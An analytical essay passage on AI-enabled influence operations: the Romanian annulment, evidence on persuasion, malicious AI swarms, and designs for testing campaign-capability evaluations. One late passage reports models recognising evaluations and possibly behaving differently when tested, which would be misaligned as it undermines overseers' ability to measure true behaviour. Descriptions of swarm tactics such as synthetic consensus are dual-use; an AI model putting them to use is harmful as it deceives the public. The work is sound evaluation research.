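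The argument resumed in November 2026, when the opposition party AUR presented a report of more than 400 pages attacking the annulment. *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026) gives the report's title as "How the vote of 9.4 million citizens was annulled". The president's office replied that the court had based its decision on opaque use of social media algorithms, unlabelled election advertising, and Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing on the campaign. The office admitted that the court's evidence had been incomplete at the time but said later checks had confirmed it.

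Days later, President Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). On December 3, he said that Georgescu had links to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, and that a separate report would give the details (24 Канал, 2026, *Російський слід у виборах Румунії*). The two statements are compatible, since Russia could have run a campaign that was not the legal basis for the ruling. But two years after the annulment, the government still had not published its report (Digi24, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*).

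None of this shows how many votes the campaign changed. The president's office argues that the court did not need to "sociologically quantify" the impact. It also says the distortion evidently affected the result, because Georgescu was at 3% in the polls two weeks before the election and won 23% of the vote. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*, quotes both claims. The first may well be right in law, since a court can find that a candidate had an unfair advantage without knowing how many voters it swayed. The second is a causal claim that rests on a comparison over time with no control group.

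Georgescu's rise could have several causes. The polls may have missed some of his supporters, and voters who disliked the established parties may have settled on him late. His open campaigning presumably also won him votes and reached many of the same people as the covert campaign.

The size of the rise is also a reason for caution. Twenty percentage points of 9.4 million votes is about 1.9 million votes. If the hidden part of the campaign had reached half of all voters, it would have had to persuade 40% of them to explain the whole increase. The video and chatbot that Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested had a lasting effect of about five points on people who had agreed to take part.

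Still, Romania may be an exception to the rule that campaigns barely change votes. The average effect of zero in American field experiments comes from general elections, where most voters rely on party labels. Georgescu had no party and was almost unknown, so learning about him could have changed some people's votes. With 13 candidates, he also needed less than a quarter of the vote to finish first. The campaign could easily have gained him several points. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know who saw the promoted videos and how their preferences changed compared with those of similar people who did not.

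### Whether the fears outrun the evidence

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that public debate overstates how much false and inflammatory content people see on social media and how much harm it does. They attribute much of this to large numbers reported without a denominator. For example, Facebook's estimate that IRA content may have reached 126 million Americans received wide coverage, but far fewer people heard that this content made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

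They also warn against using what people share to estimate what they see. In one American study they cite, 7% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Allen and colleagues studied links that users had shared more than 100 times, so their sample probably contained more false news than an ordinary feed. Even so, the flagged links received only 0.3% of the views.

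Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make a similar case about generative AI. They reviewed its role in the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The review appeared in July 2025, before most of the experiments in which recent models outperformed skilled human persuaders. Those experiments weaken any argument that AI text is unconvincing, but they do much less to weaken the argument that people are hard to reach, since the AI-assisted operations disclosed in 2026 mostly had tiny audiences.

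In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that past campaigns are a poor guide to what AI swarms could do. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They are most concerned about "synthetic consensus". People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm that appears in many communities at once could make a fringe view look like common sense. People would give this agreement far more weight than it deserves because the voices would seem independent but have one source.

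Schroeder and colleagues accept that the IRA's tweets had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. AI could plausibly post more and adapt faster. But the IRA's posts also mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and it is less clear that AI would fix this. An agent that joins a community of undecided voters and stays for months might do so if the members listen to it.

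They also suggest that a swarm could run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages. By the same sample-size formula, though, the operator would need about 7,700 views of each version to tell a post that 1% of viewers share from one that 1.5% share. Most of the disclosed operations got fewer views than that for a typical post. Finding the version that changes more minds would be harder still, because platforms show likes and shares but not opinions.

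Whether apparent agreement between fake accounts persuades people is an open question. In Usman and Williamson's simulation, four accounts had no reliable advantage over one when the number of posts was the same, but the readers were language models. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they predict depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms (2026)*, which examines the risks for Africa using Mali and Ethiopia as cases, still described the full capabilities of malicious AI swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

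The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and some of the same people have worked on both sides. Duncan Watts co-wrote both the review by Budak and colleagues and the vaccine study, which estimated a large effect. David Rand worked on the vaccine study and the swarm paper. The sceptics mostly describe the average effect of past campaigns on people in the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues say that data are scarce elsewhere and that the harms there may be more severe. Schroeder and colleagues describe what a new kind of operation could do. The sceptics could be right about every past election and still underestimate a campaign's effect on the next one, but the evidence so far gives no reason to assume that an operation works just because it is large or automated.

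### Effects other than a change of opinion

An operation can matter without persuading anyone of its message. Bail and colleagues list several outcomes they could not test, including changes in what journalists cover, how candidates behave and which issues seem important. Anecdotal evidence suggests that IRA accounts got American activists to attend rallies. A small rally changes hardly any opinions by itself, but if a local television station reports on it, viewers will hear about the issue without seeing an IRA post.

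Harassment can also silence critics, as the Chinese operation claimed in its status reports. Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm could send a journalist or politician thousands of personalised attacks that look spontaneous. By the time investigators establish that the attackers are fake, the target may have withdrawn from public life.

People may also come to distrust true information. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to Budak and colleagues. One study they cite measured far lower exposure, finding that untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people distrust a good deal of accurate news. Influence operations and warnings about them may both have contributed to this distrust.

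Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that its campaign had worked. They link the belief that Russia decided the 2016 election to doubts about Trump's legitimacy, and say that the resulting distrust may have made Americans more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020. They did not test this, and an obvious alternative explanation is that Trump himself claimed fraud. But an operator who wants people to distrust elections benefits when they believe its campaigns are powerful, whether or not that is true. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news of a secret campaign can cause as much confusion as the campaign itself.

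An alarming report on an influence operation can therefore help the operator, but not reporting it leaves the public unprotected. Exaggerated fears can also give governments an excuse for censorship. *Misinformed about misinformation* notes that some governments have used misinformation laws to stop journalists from challenging false claims, and that more than 120 journalists have been arrested or imprisoned under such laws since 2016.

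In Romania, the response to the campaign had a more certain effect than the campaign itself. The court cancelled an election in which 9.4 million people had voted. Digi24 reported that two years later, a supporter of Georgescu still called the cancellation a coup, and a political analyst described a "collective trauma". If the campaign aimed to make Romanians doubt their elections, it could have succeeded without changing any votes. The annulment may have been justified, and allowing an unlawfully financed campaign to succeed would have damaged trust in a different way.

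## Evaluation designs that would test real influence

A developer who wants to use a campaign task score instead of measuring effects on people has to show that models with higher scores have larger effects, and that this holds across different operators, topics and countries.

Improving a surrogate measure does not always improve the outcome it predicts. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress these heartbeats. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Similarly, a developer could raise a model's campaign score by training it only on account management, without making it better at changing public opinion.

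### Why six models are too few

The obvious check is to take several models, measure each one's effect on people, and calculate the correlation with their campaign scores. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. With n models, the usual significance test calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With six models, t has to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level, which means that r has to exceed about 0.81. The requirement falls slowly as the number of models grows:

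| Models tested | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

Anthropic has published numerical scores for five models on the current version of its test. If a study added a sixth model and found a correlation of 0.9 between score and influence, the 95% interval would still run from about 0.33 to 0.99, so the score could be a poor guide to influence or an excellent one. If the true correlation were 0.7, a study of six models would find a significant result only about one time in three. Researchers would need about 14 models for an 80% chance of finding one, or about 29 if the true correlation were 0.5.

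Noise makes a correlation between two measures harder to detect. If only 70% of the variation in each measure reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.9 will look like 0.63. Models from one company also share training data and methods, so five Claude models provide less information than five unrelated ones. And any two measures that improve from one release to the next will correlate, even if they have little to do with each other.

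A developer interested in only one model can measure its effect on people directly, without relying on the correlation. There are at least six ways to do this, but each leaves out some of the steps between completing campaign tasks and changing public opinion.

### Real people on a mock platform

Researchers could build a small social network, recruit people who agree to use it for several weeks, and let a model run some of the accounts. Participants would know that some accounts might be AI personas trying to influence them, but not which ones. Some communities would have no personas, some would have personas run by a low-scoring model, and others by a high-scoring one. The researchers would survey participants' opinions on the campaign's topic before, during and after the experiment.

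The human experiments at Google DeepMind are the nearest precedent, although their participants had a single conversation of at least five exchanges. In those experiments, Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether the frequency of manipulative tactics could stand in for actual influence, and found it unreliable. A campaign score needs the same kind of test and could also prove unreliable.

Because participants talk to one another, researchers have to randomise whole communities, and this raises the number of people they need by a factor of

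1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of a community and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are. With 50 people per community and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points and people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7. Detecting a three-point effect then takes about 1,100 people in each group. If each participant spends ten hours on the platform at $15 an hour, a group costs about $165,000. Testing 14 models and a control group would cost about $2.5 million in payments alone.

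This design would measure persuasive effect and persistence. It could also show whether people come to trust a persona over time, which tests on Anthropic's simulated targets can't show. It would be a weaker test of attention, because people paid to use a platform probably read more of it than they otherwise would. It wouldn't test reach or account survival, because the researchers own the platform and decide what it shows.

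### Changes to participants' own feeds

A browser extension can run an experiment inside a feed that people already use. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who installed the extension and agreed to have their feeds altered, and 1,256 completed the study. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down.

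Compared with a control group, people who saw more of these posts felt 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer. The extension added an average of about 11 posts a day to feeds where participants typically viewed 94. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

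Neither change had a significant effect on how often people liked or re-shared posts. A test that scored only engagement would have missed the experiment's effect on people's feelings.

Researchers could test a campaign by using the extension to insert posts that a model wrote for its personas. This would go further than Piccardi and colleagues, who only moved posts that real users had written. The posts should appear only in the participant's browser, so that the participant's friends, who have not consented to the study, never see them.

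The design's big advantage is that the posts compete with everything else in a real feed, so it tests whether they get attention as well as whether they persuade people. But because the researchers place the posts there, it can't test whether a platform would have shown them or removed the accounts behind them. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, and participants had to use X that way every day.

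This design is a poor way to rank models. With 727 people in that part of the experiment, the 95% interval for the 2.11-degree effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06. At that level of precision, distinguishing two models whose effects differ by half a degree would take about 23,000 people.

### Teams with and without the model

An uplift trial randomly assigns participants to work with or without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether models that do well on biology benchmarks also help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen their use.

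The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, closer but still far too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers' best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

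The intermediate results are more useful for thinking about campaign scores, because a campaign rubric also counts steps. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share that got that far was larger in the AI group. Awarding points for steps would therefore have shown an advantage for AI, even though counting finished workflows would have shown none.

In a trial of influence campaigns, teams of three could spend 40 hours each preparing a campaign on a harmless topic, such as which of two charities a community should support. Half the teams would have access to the model. Each campaign would run in its own community on the mock platform, and neither the audience nor the analysts would know which teams had the model's help. Hong and colleagues similarly hid the group assignments from the staff who assessed the results.

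Paying 60 teams at $30 an hour would cost about $216,000, and their audiences would cost about $450,000. On the earlier assumptions, and with some allowance for differences in skill, this design could detect a gap of about three points between the groups. It would probably not detect the benefit of a model that raised a team's effect from three points to four. More teams would help. So would an outcome that most campaigns achieve to some degree, since a pass mark that hardly anyone reached weakened the biology trial.

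A trial's results also depend on who takes part. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and people who used the models more did no better on the one task for which the researchers checked this. A trial limited to beginners could therefore understate what a model adds to an experienced team. Since researchers can't recruit a troll farm, they can recruit advertising and campaign staff instead.

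The trial would also train people in astroturfing, so the teams should work only on the mock platform and the researchers should leave the most effective methods out of the published paper. The trial would not test how a determined team would fare against a real platform's defences.

Such trials are also slow. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in under four months of 2026. No company could run a trial like this before every release, which is the best reason to look for a surrogate that works.

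### Openly disclosed campaigns

Reach depends on real platforms, and researchers can test it there honestly if they disclose who they are. They could give AI agents and a professional agency equal budgets to promote something such as blood donation in randomly chosen towns, and run no campaign in other towns for comparison. Every account would carry a label naming the organisation and any AI involved. Researchers would measure the outcome by counting new donors in each town's records, so the result wouldn't depend on survey responses.

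This design covers the steps from publication to action. It would also give developers a figure they lack, the cost of gaining one additional donor when a model runs the campaign and when people run it.

The cost would depend mostly on the advertising budget, which would have to be large because conventional campaigns often have effects too small to detect. Residents can't each consent to a public campaign, so the topic would have to be one where being persuaded does people no harm, and an ethics board would have to agree. Platforms would also have to permit the automated accounts.

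The design leaves out deception, the defining feature of an influence operation. An honest campaign can't use invented people who seem to agree with one another, and investigators are less of a threat to its accounts. Good results would show that a model can find and persuade an audience openly. A covert campaign might still do better even if the agents did badly, because its readers would not see a label.

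### Forecasting operations that have already happened

Retrodiction means using a model of the world to predict a past event. Researchers could test a simulator this way by giving it the accounts, follower counts and posts of a past operation, withholding the results, and comparing the audience it predicts with the audience the operation actually reached.

IO Factory would be a good simulator to test against real events, since Olejnik and colleagues leave that validation to later work. Its network, feed rule and the ways users discover posts are all adjustable, and a simulator with enough adjustable settings can match almost any single operation after the fact. Researchers would therefore have to tune the settings on some operations, then test the simulator on others without changing them.

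The scoring also needs care, because audiences differ by factors of thousands. A sensible measure is

error = log₁₀(predicted views ÷ actual views)

so that a forecast ten times too high scores 1 and one ten times too low scores −1. Take the most-viewed and least-viewed of the Rybar tweets in OpenAI's February report, which had about 150,000 views and 57. A simulator that predicted 3,000 views for both would score −1.70 and 1.72. Its average error would be almost zero, although each forecast was wrong by a factor of 50 or more. Researchers should therefore ignore the signs when they average.

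A simulator should also predict reach more accurately than a much simpler forecast. The smaller Rybar account had 827 followers and got about 0.07 views per follower. At that rate, the larger account, with 600,000 followers, would get about 41,000 views. The actual number was less than four times that. If a simulation of thousands of citizens isn't more accurate than this estimate, it adds little to a forecast of reach.

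Famous operations may appear in a language model's training data, so an accurate retrodiction of their outcomes could come from memorization. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1, so operations disclosed from August onwards are a fairer test of simulated readers based on that model.

Retrodiction requires few resources and no participants. But it can check only recorded outcomes, usually view counts, from operations that investigators caught.

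### Records from platforms and AI companies

An AI company can see which posts its model wrote for an operation, and a platform can see how long each account lasted, how many people were shown the posts, and how long they looked at them. Combining these records would supply most of the information missing from takedown reports.

Anthropic says it has already shared intelligence from its misuse cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This sharing helps others find and remove accounts, but researchers would need the platform to send back information about what the accounts had achieved.

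The combined data could, for example, separate accounts the platform removed from accounts the operator abandoned when measuring account survival. Suppose an operation starts with 100 accounts. In the first week the platform removes 20, and the operator then abandons 10 of the rest. In the second week the platform removes 14 of the remaining 70. The chance that an account in use survives two weeks of enforcement is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. Counting only the accounts still running would give 56%, because it would treat abandoned accounts as if the platform had removed them.

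An independent body could match the records and release only totals, which would protect the privacy of users who happened to see a post. The main expense would be legal and engineering work. A platform should not leave a deceptive campaign running just to see how far it spreads, but it could compare campaigns that happened to be removed at different times.

Even perfect records would leave out changes of opinion and operations that nobody detected.

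### The designs compared

| Design | Links it measures | Main cost | Main ethical limit | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock platform | Persuasive effect, persistence, trust | Paying people for weeks | Planned deception of participants | Reach and account survival |
| Changed feeds | Attention, persuasive effect | Very large samples to compare models | Other users must stay out of it | Whether a platform would show the posts |
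| Uplift trial | What a model adds to a team | Paying both teams and audiences | Teaches people to run campaigns | Real platforms and real adversaries |
| Disclosed campaign | Reach, attention, action | Advertising in many towns | The public can't consent individually | Deception and fake agreement |
| Retrodiction | Accuracy of simulated reach | Little beyond computing | Privacy of past data | Changes of opinion |
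| Shared records | Account survival, reach, attention | Legal and engineering work | Privacy, and no delay in removals | Changes of opinion and undetected operations |

Shared records and the mock platform complement each other best, because the records measure how many people a campaign reaches and the platform measures how the campaign affects them.

### A combined programme and its uncertainty

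The average effect of a typical campaign is too small for any single study to detect, but researchers could use several studies to estimate each factor separately and then multiply the results. They would estimate reach from shared records, attention from a feed experiment, and persuasive effect and persistence from the mock platform.

The table adds an invented uncertainty to each factor in the earlier invented campaign with little-known accounts. "Within 5×" means the 95% range runs from a fifth of the estimate to five times it.

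| Factor | Estimate | Uncertainty | Range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2% | Within 5× | 0.4% to 10% | 58% |
| Attention | 10% | Within 3× | 3.3% to 30% | 27% |
| Persuasive effect | 3 points | Within 2× | 1.5 to 6 points | 11% |
| Persistence | 40% | Within 1.5× | 27% to 60% | 4% |

The central estimate is still 0.0024 points. Multiplying the four uncertainties would give 5 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 45, but that assumes every factor is at its extreme at once. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, they combine as

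total = exp(√[(ln 5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²]) ≈ 8.2

The average change in opinion would then be between about 0.0003 and 0.02 points, a 68-fold range.

Learning the persuasive effect exactly would reduce the total uncertainty only from 8.2× to 7.3×, while estimating reach to within 2× instead of 5× would reduce it to 4.6×. Researchers have already measured persuasion far more carefully than reach, so the next million dollars would probably be better spent on a data-sharing agreement than on another persuasion experiment.

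Independence is an assumption that the programme should check, and the mock platform would need to recruit people like those a real campaign reaches.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either estimate alone. If both models would have the same reach, uncertainty about reach cancels when researchers divide one result by the other. This helps when a new model only writes better posts, but not when its advantage is keeping accounts active, which is the kind of advantage a campaign score is most likely to detect.

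To test the score itself, the programme would have to repeat these measurements for models across the scale, including models from other companies. Each developer would need to provide a helpful-only version, probably to a government institute or an outside evaluator, since companies are unlikely to give such models to competitors.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

The experiments that most resemble a real operation also deceive people the most. The Zurich researchers made their study realistic by running it on Reddit without asking the forum's permission, and they dropped the study after the forum found out.

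People can agree in advance to some deception. Researchers can tell them in the consent form that some accounts may be artificial and misleading, and that these will be identified at the end of the study. The warning will probably make some participants more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary platform, so the measured effect may be smaller than the real one. Researchers could estimate this bias by giving some participants a prominent reminder during the study and others only the original form.

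At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of each session with a video, written information and a required quiz to check their understanding. Once researchers have explained which claims were misleading, they can no longer learn how long the original effect would have lasted, but if they wait two months to debrief, some participants will believe something false in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to debrief at once about anything that could affect someone's health, money or vote, and to study persistence only with arguments that are one-sided but true. Researchers should also ask for opinions again after the debriefing, since an explanation doesn't always undo an effect.

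These limits restrict what researchers can learn. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used mild outcomes as an indicator of serious ones. An ethical study of voter suppression can't suppress votes. Even with unlimited funding, experiments will therefore differ somewhat from the dangers they are meant to assess, and a developer who waits for direct proof of the worst case will never get it.

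### Harder tests and models that recognise them

Since Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score on Anthropic's test, the next version of the test needs to be able to measure stronger performance. Adding steps to the rubric would help only until another model completes them. A scale without a maximum would stay useful for longer. For example, the test could record how many simulated users a campaign reaches for each account it loses, or set the campaign against a second model that hunts for fake accounts and improves as the operator does. Human specialists could play the defenders in some runs.

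A harder test isn't necessarily more valid. Raising the number of accounts a model must manage from 100 to 500 may rank models more finely, but it still measures the same skill. Developers should base new difficulties on records of what stops real operations. Takedown reports suggest that more operations fail because they can't find an audience than because they run out of content.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem for evaluations. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test affected a real choice. In November 2026, the company reported signs of this in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or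 size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Those audits were separate from the campaign test, but the objection applies to that test too. Anthropic could run the same campaign on obviously artificial platforms and on realistic ones, then report the difference in scores.

### Acting on an inconclusive result

When Anthropic reported the inconclusive result, it gave no date for the more realistic evaluation it was building. It also didn't say which safeguards it would add, beyond those it was already strengthening, if the model turned out to be Tier 2. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much difference the uncertainty made.

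How far a high score should raise concern depends on how often harmless models also get one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could run an effective campaign by itself. Suppose also that 95% of models with that ability would score in the Tier 2 range, and so would 60% of models without it. After a high score, the chance rises to

(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 15%

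After a low score it would fall to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but a test with no human audience will tend to produce this pattern.

Whether 15% justifies action depends on the action. A safeguard is worth adopting when

chance of danger × harm the safeguard would prevent > cost of the safeguard

If a model is dangerous, closer monitoring of political accounts and withholding the model might each prevent 20 units of harm. If monitoring has drawbacks equal to one unit of harm and withholding has drawbacks equal to 10, monitoring is worth doing when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%, while withholding requires a chance above 50%. An inconclusive result can therefore justify monitoring the accounts but not withholding the model.

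The argument for precaution is that waiting for conclusive proof would in practice mean never acting. A covert campaign may be over before anyone measures its effect, and nobody can fairly rerun an election it has distorted. Ethical experiments also can't reproduce the worst cases.

Anthropic already accepts some of this reasoning in cybersecurity. When Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, proved better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and knowingly kept blocking some harmless requests while it improved its classifiers.

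The same example shows how acting on a weak measure can do harm. Health agencies, charities and small parties do things that look like steps in an influence campaign, such as dividing an audience into groups and writing for each. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user asked for a scene for a novel, about a deceptive phone call concerning polling places. Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the caller's script. A stricter model might refuse the novelist, while the operator could switch to an open-weight model the same day.

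A score that every new model reaches is no longer informative. If an "inconclusive" result automatically led to tighter restrictions, each release would bring more restrictions even if no one had learned anything about influence.

The present evidence justifies precautions that take few resources and are easy to reverse, such as monitoring, keeping helpful-only versions secure and telling platforms about suspicious accounts, but not withholding a model based on its campaign score alone.

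A developer should also decide in advance which result would move a model into Tier 2 and which would rule that out. It could publish these criteria with a date for the human study. If the date passes without a study, the developer should treat the model as Tier 2 until it completes the study. Otherwise it would have little reason to finish a test that might restrict its own product, and the model's status could remain inconclusive indefinitely.
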